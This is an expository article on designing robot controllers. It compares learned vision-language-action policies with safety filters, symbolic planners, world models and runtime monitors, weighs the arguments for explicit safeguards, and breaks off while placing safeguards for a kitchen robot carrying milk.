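# Combining learned robot policies with safety monitors, symbolic plans and predictive models

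## The parts of a robot controller

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers used to write nearly all of it by hand. In the robots that laboratories now want to put into homes, much of it is a learned policy, a neural network trained to turn sensor readings, and often an instruction in words, into motor commands. Many roboticists expect a capable robot to need other parts around that network, such as fixed limits on motion, task plans that a program can check, models that predict outcomes, monitors that detect failure, and people the robot can ask. Others expect more data and larger networks to make most of those parts unnecessary.

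Most robots at work today are older and simpler than the ones either group has in mind. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, count about five million industrial robots, most of which repeat a single task, and call the more versatile AI robots "glitchy". They also calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day, which explains the interest in extra parts.

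Fetching a cup of milk is a dull task, but it involves most of what makes robot control hard. When its owner asks for the milk, a household robot with an arm carries the cup across the kitchen to the table. A power strip lies on the worktop along the way, and a person may walk in at any moment.

### The control loop

The robot repeats a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors take measurements. Software uses them to estimate where the cup, the arm and the table are, then selects an action. A low-level controller converts the action into motor commands, and the next measurements show the result. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that each action changes both the world and what the sensors will read next, so a mistake carries over into later decisions. If the gripper closes and the cup is not in it, the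 position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp may have been a poor one for that cup, or the command may have arrived late, and an engineer cannot tell which from the missed grasp alone.

Parts of the cycle run at different speeds. A slipping cup needs a firmer grip within milliseconds, while choosing a route to the table can take a second or two. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, gives typical numbers. One network sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. A second network turns camera images and touch into target positions for those joints 200 times a second, and a slower model interprets the scene and the instruction. In the company's earlier system, described in *Helix*, the slow model ran 7 to 9 times a second, so the fast network, running 200 times a second, issued between 22 and 29 commands for every update from the slow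 one. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers about 20 centimetres between those updates. If only the slow model can recognise the person, the robot's information about their position is out of date by at least that much when the next update arrives.

### How engineers train a policy

Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, people repeatedly steer the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and their commands at each instant. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded reading is close to the recorded command. For the first Helix, Figure collected about 500 hours of remote operation. It used a model of images and text to write an instruction that could have led to the motion in each video clip, so that the network could learn to associate words with movements.

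A well-known weakness of imitation is compounding errors, in which small mistakes lead to larger ones. The people who demonstrated the task kept the cup level, so if the policy lets it tip by a few degrees, the readings no longer quite match anything in the recordings. The next command is then a little worse, and the cup tips further. Roboticists call a situation unlike the training data "out of distribution". *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, describes one remedy, an algorithm named DAgger. The partly trained policy controls the robot, an expert supplies the correct command for each state the robot reaches, and engineers add those labels to the data and train the policy again.

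In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Trial and error on a real robot is slow and can damage it, so much of it happens in simulation. Figure trained the fastest network of Helix 02 entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments with randomly varied conditions so that the result would carry over to real robots. Figure trained it to track more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, so the method combines imitation and reinforcement learning. Figure says the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

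### Vision-language-action models and action chunks

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy built on a model of images and text. Developers start with a network already trained to link images of things such as mugs and kitchens to the words for them, then attach a second network, the action head, that outputs robot actions. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an action head to a model with 552 billion parameters and keeps that model unchanged while training the rest on robot demonstrations. With 10 demonstrations per task, it reached 87.8% success on one set of simulated tasks, slightly more than a 2-billion-parameter model reached with 50.

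This saves a lot of human labour, but the policy is still sensitive to its surroundings. When trained on the full set of demonstrations instead of 10 per task, ScaleVLA policies succeeded in about 97% and 99% of trials on two sets of simulated tabletop tasks. When the researchers changed the objects or the scene without retraining the policies, the average success rate fell to 45.1%, compared with 31.3% for the best smaller model.

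Large models are slow, so VLAs output a short sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains that this spreads the computation of one pass through the large network over many control steps. Yu and colleagues' policy took a median of 216 milliseconds per chunk on four data-centre graphics processors. In one set of tests, the policy predicted 16 actions, the robot executed the first eight, and the policy then computed a new chunk from fresh images.

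While executing a chunk, the robot does not respond to new information. At 20 commands a second, eight actions last 0.4 seconds. With computing time included, the last action is based on a camera image more than half a second old. If someone steps into the kitchen just after that image is taken, the chunk does not account for them. Engineers can shorten this period by having the robot execute fewer of the predicted actions. They can also remove the pause between chunks. In the scheme that *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes, the robot keeps executing the old chunk while the processor computes the next. This makes the motion smoother, but each new chunk still starts from an image taken before the computation began.

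Most current VLAs generate the chunk by flow matching. During training, a program takes a demonstrated chunk $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the chunk with the noise: $A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau A$. The network receives the mixture, $\tau$, the robot's state and the features of the image and instruction, and training pushes its output towards $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time the controller starts from fresh noise and takes a few steps along the direction the network outputs. If one entry of the chunk starts at −1 and the network's output for it stays at 4, four steps of one quarter each bring it to 3. Yu and colleagues use four steps; *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) gives ten as typical. Diffusion,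 an older method, trains a network to remove noise from a corrupted chunk a little at a time. Both methods start from noise because there is often more than one good motion, and different noise can lead to different motions. For example, the arm can pass a kettle on the left or on the right, but a network trained to output the average of the two would hit the kettle.

Engineers can also adjust a trained policy's behavior by choosing its input noise. *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that leaves the VLA frozen and trains a second policy to choose the noise. The second policy learns from the reward the robot collects over the whole chunk of actions that follows each choice.

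### Physical and semantic safety

Until recently, roboticists used "safety" to mean only physical safety, which *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines as avoiding an unsafe set of physical states. Examples include a vehicle colliding, an arm dropping its load, a humanoid falling over, and a machine pressing too hard on a human partner. Engineers can describe such states in terms of distances, speeds and forces, and decades of control theory build on these descriptions.

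Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and who is present. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and leaving a blanket on a space heater. The robot doesn't hit anything or use too much force in any of these cases, and a blanket on a heater has the same geometry as a blanket on a box. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, and nobody has a satisfactory way to write them as regions in a space of positions and velocities.

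A robot in the kitchen violates physical safety if its arm swings into a person who has just walked in. Setting the cup down on the power strip violates semantic safety, even if the robot does it gently and touches nothing else. This second error may do no harm for an hour, until someone knocks the cup. Sinha and colleagues treat the two kinds of safety as ends of a spectrum. Toward the semantic end, judgments depend more on context, and the delay between error and injury is longer. They leave open whether one set of methods can cover the whole spectrum.

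### The parts around the policy

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a particular action. Given the current camera image and a proposed swing of the arm, it might predict that milk will run over the rim.

A symbolic plan is a sequence of named steps, each with preconditions and effects that a program can check. For example, the step "pick up the cup" requires an empty gripper and ends with the cup in it. Such a plan depends on grounding, which means deciding from sensor data whether a statement like "the gripper is empty" is true.

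A safety filter changes or blocks a motor command so that the robot stays within stated physical limits. It might slow the arm when a person comes near and leave all other commands unchanged. A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the robot is no longer allowed to follow the learned policy. If the gripper is holding a full cup, the fallback controller might only stop the robot smoothly and keep the cup upright.

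A runtime monitor watches the robot at work and raises an alarm when failure is likely. It does not control the robot's movements, so its usefulness depends on what the alarm triggers, such as the fallback controller or a call to a person. Semantic review checks whether an instruction or action is harmful given what the objects and people in the scene are. It should reject the power strip as a place to put the milk, because a filter that works with distances and forces cannot detect that hazard.

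One network may perform several of these functions. World-action models, which *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) covers alongside ordinary VLAs, learn to predict both the actions and how the scene will change. The scene prediction is made inside the policy, so a separate program cannot easily inspect it.

### From Shakey to paired models

Several of these parts are older than robot learning. Between 1966 and 1972 the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's reports. The lowest of Shakey's five levels was the vehicle and its radio links. The second held simple commands such as "roll" and "tilt", and the third held packaged skills such as "push". The top two were a planner named STRIPS, which assembled the skills into symbolic plans, and an executive, which ran and monitored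 each plan. All of this relied on an explicit model of the rooms and boxes. The researchers made the world easier to model by painting the boxes in plain colours, arranging the lighting to remove most shadows, and choosing floor tiles with no visible markings.

The approach did badly outside such rooms. Gat (1998) gives two reasons in the history *On Three-Layer Architectures*. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and if one step had an unexpected outcome, the robot carried out the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to reach its stop button.

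Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed instead dividing the controller into layers of behaviour. The lowest layer only avoided contact with objects, but it was a complete, working controller. The next layer made the robot wander, the one above that made it explore, and each could override the outputs of those below. If a higher layer was late, the lower ones still produced sensible behaviour. These robots were quick, but there was a limit to what they could do. Gat reports that the most ambitious of them, a soda-can collector named Herbert, has no flawless run on record, and quotes engineers who found they could not change a low layer without redesigning the whole controller.

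At least three research groups then independently arrived at a compromise with three layers. A controller with almost no memory ties sensors directly to motors. A sequencer keeps track of what has happened so far and chooses which behaviour the controller runs. A deliberator does the slow work of planning and searching. In Gat's account, designers wrote the controller's routines to detect their own failures, an early form of runtime monitoring, because routines that never fail are impossible on real robots. Gat's robot Alfred also had an early safety filter, a small routine that ran at all times, whatever the upper layers were doing. It stopped the robot for a near obstacle, slowed it for a farther one, and let it speed up again only gradually after a run of clear readings.

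Learning was first applied to low-level control. From about 2015 researchers trained single networks end to end, from camera pixels to motor commands, though as *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes, each success was limited to particular tasks and robots. VLAs reduced that limitation. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), from Google DeepMind, presented a VLA that could learn a new short task from as few as 100 demonstrations, together with a separate model for reasoning about scenes. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the reasoning model in the July 2026 version plans the steps and tracks progress while the VLA moves the robot.

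Recent systems again pair a slow planner with a fast controller, but both are now trained networks. General-purpose models can now also control a robot directly, as Yu and colleagues note of GPT-6 Astra, but repeated reasoning makes each decision slow and costly. Gat attributed the original division between planner and controller to their speed relative to how fast the surroundings change. A fast enough planner could in principle run inside the controller, but nobody could build one in 1998.

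## Arguments for and against adding explicit parts

An explicit part has rules, limits or steps that a person can read and check, such as a cap on gripping force or a symbolic plan for fetching the milk. Engineers also put parts around a policy that are not explicit, such as world models and many monitors, which are trained networks. Roboticists therefore disagree about both how many parts a robot should have and how much of their content people should write.

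In May 2025, six roboticists debated the motion "data will solve robotics and automation" at ICRA, the largest robotics research conference. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data; Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park for mathematical models; and Animesh Garg for a hybrid. The debate appeared in print as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of explicit parts mostly rely on four arguments, about reliability, coverage, assurance and data.

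### Reliability

The reliability argument starts with a calculation by Rachman and colleagues that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes. It also has two other premises, that training will not remove those mistakes soon and that an added part will catch many of them. If both are true, a robot that works near people should have the added part.

An added part can catch mistakes or cause more of them, depending on how engineers connect it. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them mistakes. A monitor that catches 90 of those mistakes is a large gain, but if it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 9,900 correct movements, it interrupts the robot unnecessarily 99 times a day. A part that the task depends on is worse, because the task fails whenever that part does. Three such modules, each right 99% of the time and failing independently, all succeed only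 about 97% of the time. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) makes this criticism of robots that use language models as task planners, where errors cascade through perception, reasoning and control. The case for adding parts is therefore much stronger for backups than for longer pipelines.

Better training could also reduce mistakes without adding explicit parts. A policy that acted 10,000 times a day and was right 99.99% of the time would average one mistake a day. And some mistakes do little harm. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) describes package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, but human operators help out, and the machines have sorted more than 100 million packages. Goldberg credits their success to a mix of learning and older engineering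 methods, but doesn't compare them with a sorter that learned everything.

### Coverage

Sinha and colleagues conclude that no training pipeline can cover every situation a robot will meet, because the world is too open-ended. Learned policies do worse in situations unlike their training data, as ScaleVLA did. If both points hold, they are a reason to add a part that does not depend on training data.

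Homes present many such situations. Brooks, the roboticist behind the layered controllers of the 1980s, writes in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory has yet demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He dismisses the "homes" in humanoid videos as film sets with wide walkways and nobody around. The missing data also tend to matter most for safety. Sinha and colleagues note that most collectors record only successes, and that recording dangerous situations may endanger people.

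A policy that generalises well does not need to have encountered every situation. At the ICRA debate, Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the set of demonstrations grew across tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that programmers had previously written by hand. People who write rules cannot foresee every situation either, so the coverage argument also counts against many explicit parts. It supports explicit rules best when they apply everywhere. An arm that slows whenever anything comes within half a metre does not have to distinguish a child from a chair, but a rule against putting drinks near electrical equipment works only if the robot can recognise the equipment.

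### Assurance

Engineers can analyse a small explicit part in a way that they cannot analyse a network with billions of parameters. The assurance argument is that the small part should therefore make the final decisions about safety. The argument's most prominent industrial supporter is the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in systems that turn pixels directly into steering. Waymo's cars have a separate layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and the company calls that choice "non-negotiable". Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, gave another reason in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate."

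Kaelbling similarly warned at ICRA of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Goldberg adds that separate modules have a practical benefit because engineers can test, repair or replace one without touching the others.

But a guarantee about the explicit part holds only if its inputs are right. A proof that the arm will stop 20 centimetres short of a person depends on the robot locating that person correctly, usually with a learned perception model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety across the layers of a robot, argue for this reason that engineers cannot establish safety one component at a time. A perception model that is harmless on its own becomes hazardous once its output drives motors. An attacker can cause a collision by fooling the laser scanner, and a check on the meaning of the robot's instructions would not catch it.

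Waymo's own validation layer complicates the argument further, because the limits it enforces may be explicit, but much of the machinery that applies them is learned. The layer is "AI-based" and draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. The fleet has also had problems. Brooks reports that Waymo pulled back from freeway driving in May 2026 after a number of safety incidents, though these may have had nothing to do with the layer. A partial guarantee is still worth having, because the alternative is to rely on trials alone, and showing that a failure is very rare takes an enormous number of them.

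### Data

Goldberg's editorial is the best-known statement of the data argument. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A robot policy needs video paired with motor commands, and the largest such dataset Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year's worth. Goldberg calculates that, at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away.

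Goldberg argues that neither simulation nor online video is an adequate source of training data for robot manipulation. Simulation works for flying and walking, but in manipulation an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet extract precise three-dimensional finger motion from it. Goldberg proposes using hand-built geometry and physics to make robots good enough for paid work, then collecting data as they work. Ambi's robots gathered 22 years of data this way in four years.

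The most direct test comes from *TiPToP* (2026), a system that joins ready-made vision and language models to a planner, which searches for a sequence of steps and for arm motions that can carry them out. With no robot training data, TiPToP beat every VLA and world-action model that had not trained on data like the test tasks on five of nine tasks. On one task, placing one object next to another, it also beat models that had trained on such data. This strongly supports the claim that structure can replace demonstrations, though on the other four tasks at least one of the models without such training did as well or better. People also still have to build TiPToP's skills, and it transfers to new tasks only within the skills it already has.

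The 100,000-year figure is much weaker evidence. It assumes that collection stays at its 2025 rate, but if the stock of robot data doubled every year, it would grow from one year's worth to 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, from the robotics researcher's newsletter It Can Think, gives a reason to expect fast growth: a complete four-armed kit for recording demonstrations costs a little over $30,000, about what one research arm used to cost. The figure also assumes that robots need as much data of their own as language models need text, which ScaleVLA's results with few demonstrations give reason to doubt.

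### The bitter lesson

Opponents of built-in structure usually begin with *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that building researchers' knowledge into a system helps at first, but later the gains level off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. A general method that can use far more computing power then overtakes the system. In speech recognition, for example, statistical methods beat systems that relied on what people knew about words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

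Several robot and car companies have also moved away from explicit parts. Figure replaced its hand-written balance and movement code with a network. Tesla dropped its modular driving software, and a couple of years later its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that modules were easier to debug but "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Even Waymo, which defends an explicit check, says that separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights became unmaintainable "spaghetti" as the system grew.

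Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, replies that the famous successes were never purely learned. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands before learning starts. Image networks are built to treat a cat in the corner of a picture like a cat in the middle. Language models receive text divided into tokens. Brooks thinks hands need touch, but nobody has a comparable way to record and replay it. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In one laboratory video, a person takes seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it, and four times as long with numbed fingertips.

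This is a good objection to training robot hands from video alone, but a weak argument for adding planners or safety filters. Sutton's essay already allows for image networks built around convolution. Brooks's complaint is also partly out of date. It criticised Figure in September 2025 for ignoring touch, but in January 2026 Figure announced that Helix 02 uses fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. Brooks does suggest one use for plans, since people seem to follow a plan for a delicate task and adjust it by feel, but wants the robot to learn such plans.

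Sutton's bitter lesson is also narrower than its popular use suggests. Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computing power, learning and search, and TiPToP's planner is a search program. He argues against building in knowledge of how to do a task, whereas a limit on force is a requirement the robot must meet however it does the task. The chess programs that beat people by searching still had the rules of chess written into them. The lesson is therefore a serious warning against hand-writing a grasping routine, but a much weaker one against limiting an arm's speed near a child.

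### New failures between modules

Sinha and colleagues warn that individually safe parts can be unsafe when combined. If two layers represent the world differently or run on different clocks, the robot may act in a way that neither layer would have produced alone.

Suppose the policy has just issued eight actions to move a cup of milk over the table and begin lowering it. A person walks past, and the safety filter slows the arm. If the controller keeps to the original schedule, it starts lowering the cup before it is over the table, and the milk ends up on the floor. This happens even though the filter enforced its limit and the actions were appropriate when the policy chose them. A mismatch of representation is a different problem, which could occur if the planner recorded only that the cup is "in the gripper" and not how far it has tipped.

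Figure objects that some jobs have no natural boundary at which to divide them. Lifting a load changes a humanoid's balance, and taking a step changes its reach. A robot with separate controllers for its legs and arms ends up walking, stopping, steadying itself, reaching, grasping and walking again. In a video, a robot using Figure's unified controller, Helix 02, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, in 61 actions, without stopping for help. Figure doesn't report how often the robot succeeds at this task.

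Merging the modules does not remove the problem. Helix 02 still has three networks, each running at a different speed. Sinha and colleagues also describe how a single model can produce a sensible plan and then act against it. An engineer can log what passes between a separate planner and controller and see where they disagreed, but finding such a disagreement inside one network is much harder. Sinha and colleagues consider it an open question whether networks will learn internal boundaries that still work in new settings.

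A shortage of robot data may also have caused some of the early failures of modular robots. The newsletter It Can Think describes SayCan, a Google system from about 2021 in which a language model chose among the robot's skills. The skills worked only in certain contexts and did not combine well. The newsletter attributes this mainly to the lack of data, which would have left the skills weak under any architecture.

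### Lost performance and trained-in safety

Explicit parts can make a robot slower and more hesitant. Sinha and colleagues write that a robot that often hands control to a person can overwhelm its operators, add delay and defeat the purpose of a general-purpose machine. Brooks lists three groups of people who already support Waymo's cars: customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open.

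Explicit parts vary a lot in how much they reduce a robot's performance. A force limit that the arm rarely reaches has almost no effect, and some parts improve performance. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a Tufts University experiment in which a symbolic planner paired with learned components beat VLAs on a stacking puzzle while using far less energy. Its author, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of purely neural AI, acknowledges that the researchers built the system only for that task.

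An alternative proposal is to train the policy itself to act safely. Language models learned much of their safe behaviour in further training after pretraining, and robot developers could try the same, for instance by penalising actions that approach a physical limit. A policy trained this way would have no separate filter that could become mismatched with it, and it could choose a safe route from the start instead of being stopped halfway along a dangerous one.

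Sinha and colleagues take the idea seriously but see several obstacles. Practice on real robots is expensive and dangerous, and it produces few of the rare events that matter most. Developers can generate some of those events with a world model, but world models predict poorly in situations their training data did not cover. Further training may also erode the general competence that made the model useful. Feng and colleagues add that teaching a model to refuse harmful text does not check whether a motion is physically safe, because an innocent instruction can lead to a dangerous movement.

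A policy still needs to be trained to act safely when a separate check is added. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains its driving models to produce safe and lawful actions, then runs a separate check on their output. Better training leaves fewer errors for the check to catch, and the check catches some of those that remain.

### A safeguard as general as the robot

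Designers of kitchen robots face the same difficulty Tesla had with codifying values, because nobody can write a rule for every semantic hazard. They might write one about milk and power strips, but the next instruction could be to clean the kitchen, which, as Sinha and colleagues note, a robot must do without mixing bleach and ammonia. Someone might also ask the robot to switch off a building's electricity, which is fine during scheduled maintenance but dangerous at other times. This objection doesn't apply to physical limits such as a speed cap, which needs no list of hazards. For everything else, designers need a safeguard that can recognise hazards nobody wrote down.

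Sinha and colleagues suggest that such safeguards may have to be "safety generalists", with an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's range of tasks. A safeguard small enough to analyse will miss most semantic hazards. Catching them will probably require another large trained model, as hard to analyse as the policy and with gaps in its own training data. The assurance argument for explicit parts is then much weaker, and the coverage argument applies to the safeguard as well as the policy.

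The second model may still help if it makes different mistakes from the policy. Suppose the policy chooses a dangerous action once in 1,000 tasks, and the safeguard misses one dangerous action in 100. If the errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If the safeguard misses every dangerous action the policy chooses, the rate stays at one in 1,000. Two models built on the same vision-language model could easily be closer to the second case, so designers have a reason to give them different data, sensors or methods.

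A safeguard also has an easier job than the policy in one respect, because it has to recognise that milk should not be placed on a power strip but does not have to carry the milk. How much smaller the safeguard can be as a result is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between hazards such as spills and food allergies.

Designers can also narrow the robot's job. A Waymo car only drives, and written laws govern driving. Its validation layer does not have to cover household hazards, such as a one-year-old choking on a blueberry. Waymo's record is therefore weaker evidence for household robots than it first appears.

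### Permanent, temporary or only for safety

Kaelbling, Billard and Park argue that robots will still need explicit models. Billard points out that real-world robot data are scarce and tasks vary endlessly. Park adds that physics and biology supply principles of motion and force that data alone do not fully capture. Garg and Marcus also favour adding explicit parts. Garg proposes a hybrid, and Marcus wants networks to recognise patterns and classical programs to help with planning and reasoning. Marcus calls this a starting point and "not a panacea".

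Goldberg regards explicit parts as a temporary aid. In the editorial, he accepts Sutton's lesson and expects learned systems to overtake hand-built engineering eventually, but doubts that investors and the public will wait that long. *It Can Think* presents a similar view, which is a change for its author, who used to favour planning and modular methods. It predicts that future robots will consist of modules trained end to end.

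The remaining position is that explicit parts should be used only for safety. Waymo comes closest to this position. It uses a few large models for driving and a separate check on their output, but it also gives the driving models detailed maps. Feng and colleagues want hardware limits and checks during operation alongside a well-trained model, but they don't argue that the rest of the robot should be learned.

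Some people's views do not fit neatly on either side. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks predicts that developers will surround language models with mechanisms "to keep them boxed in". A passage reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2026) makes the point more strongly, saying that more training does not necessarily help and "Boxing things in does." But Brooks is writing there only about language models and the years to 2036. Tedrake, who argued for data on stage, said that robotics will "probably need both data and models" and that which should lead is unsettled.

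If Goldberg is right, engineered parts should disappear as working robots collect more data. Waymo's history fits this prediction for the driving task, where large models took over the work of many small modules, but not for safety, where the company added a check and insists on keeping it. Waymo is one company with a single, heavily regulated task, but its experience is the most extensive that anyone in this dispute can cite, and it supports keeping explicit limits after the hand-built task structure has gone.

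## Deciding where each safeguard sits

An engineer who wants to stop a robot arm from hitting people can train the policy to avoid them, write a program that checks every motor command, or wire a sensor to the brakes. The choice is easier if the engineer starts from the hazards instead of the available parts. For each hazard, the engineer writes down the information needed to recognise it, the time available to react, and the harm if the safeguard fails. The engineer can then rule out places where the safeguard would lack that information or react too slowly. Greater potential harm justifies more effort to keep the safeguard independent of the policy.

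### Six possible places

Safety training adds no delay when the robot runs. But as *ActFovea* (2026) notes, it requires training data, computing power and access to the model's parameters, which a company using someone else's VLA may not have. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to steer a robot through simulated city streets with a three-second delay before each action. The trained model had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres of progress, compared with 17.8 for the same model given only instructions. Even the lower rate is far too high for a real pavement.

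A safeguard can also act while the policy generates actions. A flow-matching or diffusion policy builds each action chunk over several steps, so a program can push the unfinished chunk away from an obstacle at every step. The robot may then pass the kettle on the other side instead of stopping in front of it. However, these methods depend on the policy's internal workings, so a designer who replaces the policy may have to rebuild the safeguard too. *How VLAs Fail Differently (2026)* describes two methods for diffusion policies as specific to that architecture.

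A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors, so it receives the actual command, whatever reasoning produced it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains (2026)* stresses that such a filter works independently of how engineers trained the main controller. A typical filter makes the smallest change that keeps the robot within its limits. According to *Intervention-Robust VLA (2026)*, however, the corrected command can still take the robot into a state that no demonstration covered, where the policy's next actions are unreliable and the task fails. The paper's remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations, so adding a filter may also mean retraining the policy.

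A check between the planner and the policy receives a step such as "put the cup on the table" before the robot starts to move. It usually has seconds to run, and it can take into account what the objects are. But it has no information about the motion that will follow, so it can miss a harmless step that the policy carries out dangerously. Some systems therefore place checks at more than one point. *Towards Agentic Robots (2026)* lists SafeGate, which screens a command and then monitors the task as it runs.

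Separate hardware, such as a distance sensor with its own processor and a direct connection to the brakes, can keep working when the main computer crashes. Feng and colleagues call a robot's physical layer, which includes its sensors, actuators and power supply, "the last line of defense against physical harm".

Safeguards outside the robot include fences, a person with a stop button, and rules about where the robot may work. A family that keeps the robot out of the nursery does not need software that recognises every danger to a baby. But the rule works only if the family follows it, and a person with a stop button is often too slow.

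### Information and independence

A safeguard that uses the policy's own camera images and internal features has a lot of information about what the robot is about to do. But if those features represent a crouching child as a chair, the safeguard makes the same mistake as the policy. A laser scanner wired to the brakes shares almost nothing with the policy, so it can still stop the arm. It also stops the arm for a real chair, because it measures only distance.

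Independence is a matter of degree. Two parts can share a camera but run on different computers, or use different sensors but learn from the same data. ActFovea, for example, checks whether camera images, the robot's state and its action chunks are consistent. If it confirms that the policy is receiving a frozen image, it triggers a safe failure. It shares the policy's camera, but a camera fault leaves the joint readings intact, so it can detect the fault from the mismatch between the images and those readings.

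When harm would be severe and fast, the safeguard's independence from the policy should usually come first, even if that causes some unnecessary stops. When recognising the hazard depends on context, the designer has to accept a safeguard that shares more with the policy. Some hazards need both kinds of safeguard. A reasoning model might recognise a toddler and lower the arm's speed limit, while separate hardware enforces a fixed maximum that the model cannot raise and that still applies if the model misses the toddler.

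*Vision-Language-Action Safety (2026)*, a survey, points out that layered safeguards may issue contradictory commands and that researchers mostly study them in isolation. Giving priority to any safeguard that commands a stop is a reasonable default for an arm bolted to a bench, but a poor one for a humanoid in the middle of a step, which may fall over.

### The time available

Suppose a robot moves at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react, and then brakes with deceleration $a$. The distance it needs to stop is

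$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot's stopping distance is the distance it covers before braking starts plus the distance it covers while braking. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the robot covers 0.1 metres while braking. Its total stopping distance is therefore 0.2 metres with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, 1.1 metres with 1 second, and 20.1 metres with 20 seconds. When a safeguard is slow, better brakes barely shorten the stopping distance, because nearly all of it comes from the delay.

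These figures are for a person standing still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second while it reacts and brakes, the three distances rise to 0.65, 2.9 and 50.4 metres.

Reasoning models are too slow by this calculation. Xu and colleagues tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found average response times between 4.9 and 40.4 seconds per decision. At 1 metre per second, a robot that relied on the fastest would need about 5 metres to stop, which is more than many kitchens have. The designer could slow the robot down, but with 2 metres of clear space and a 20-second reaction time, it could move at only about 10 centimetres per second and would be slow to bring the milk.

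The same researchers measured the effect of the delay by running the models on identical simulated routes, with the city either frozen or still moving while the model was deciding. The models reached the destination about equally often, in 91.3% of frozen runs and 94.1% of moving ones. But collisions rose from 3.3 per run in the frozen city to 40.7 in the moving one, and the share of runs with no safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. About 84% of the collisions in the moving city happened while the model was deciding.

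Raising the models' reasoning effort above the default slightly reduced collisions during actions, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but increased collisions during deliberation from 34.3 to 56.1. These totals overstate the number of separate accidents, since one sustained contact can count several times. The models had no fast controller to correct their choices, so the experiment is strong evidence against using a slow model as the only protection for people nearby, but we can infer much less from it about using one alongside faster parts.

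A designer can use a slow model by keeping the robot still while the model runs. *VoLo (2026)* describes a system that does this when the model must reason mid-task, and otherwise uses the model to monitor motions in progress. A stationary robot needs no stopping distance, although people can still walk into it. A slow model can also check a motion before it begins, or set limits that a faster component enforces. If models become much faster, the designer can repeat the calculation with the new reaction time.

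### Four hazards in the kitchen

The table applies the procedure to the robot carrying milk to the table. The times are rough estimates for this example.

| Hazard | Information needed | Time to react | Harm if the safeguard fails | Main place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm swings towards a person who walks in | Distance to the nearest object and how fast it is approaching | About a quarter of a second | Injury | Separate hardware that slows or stops the arm |
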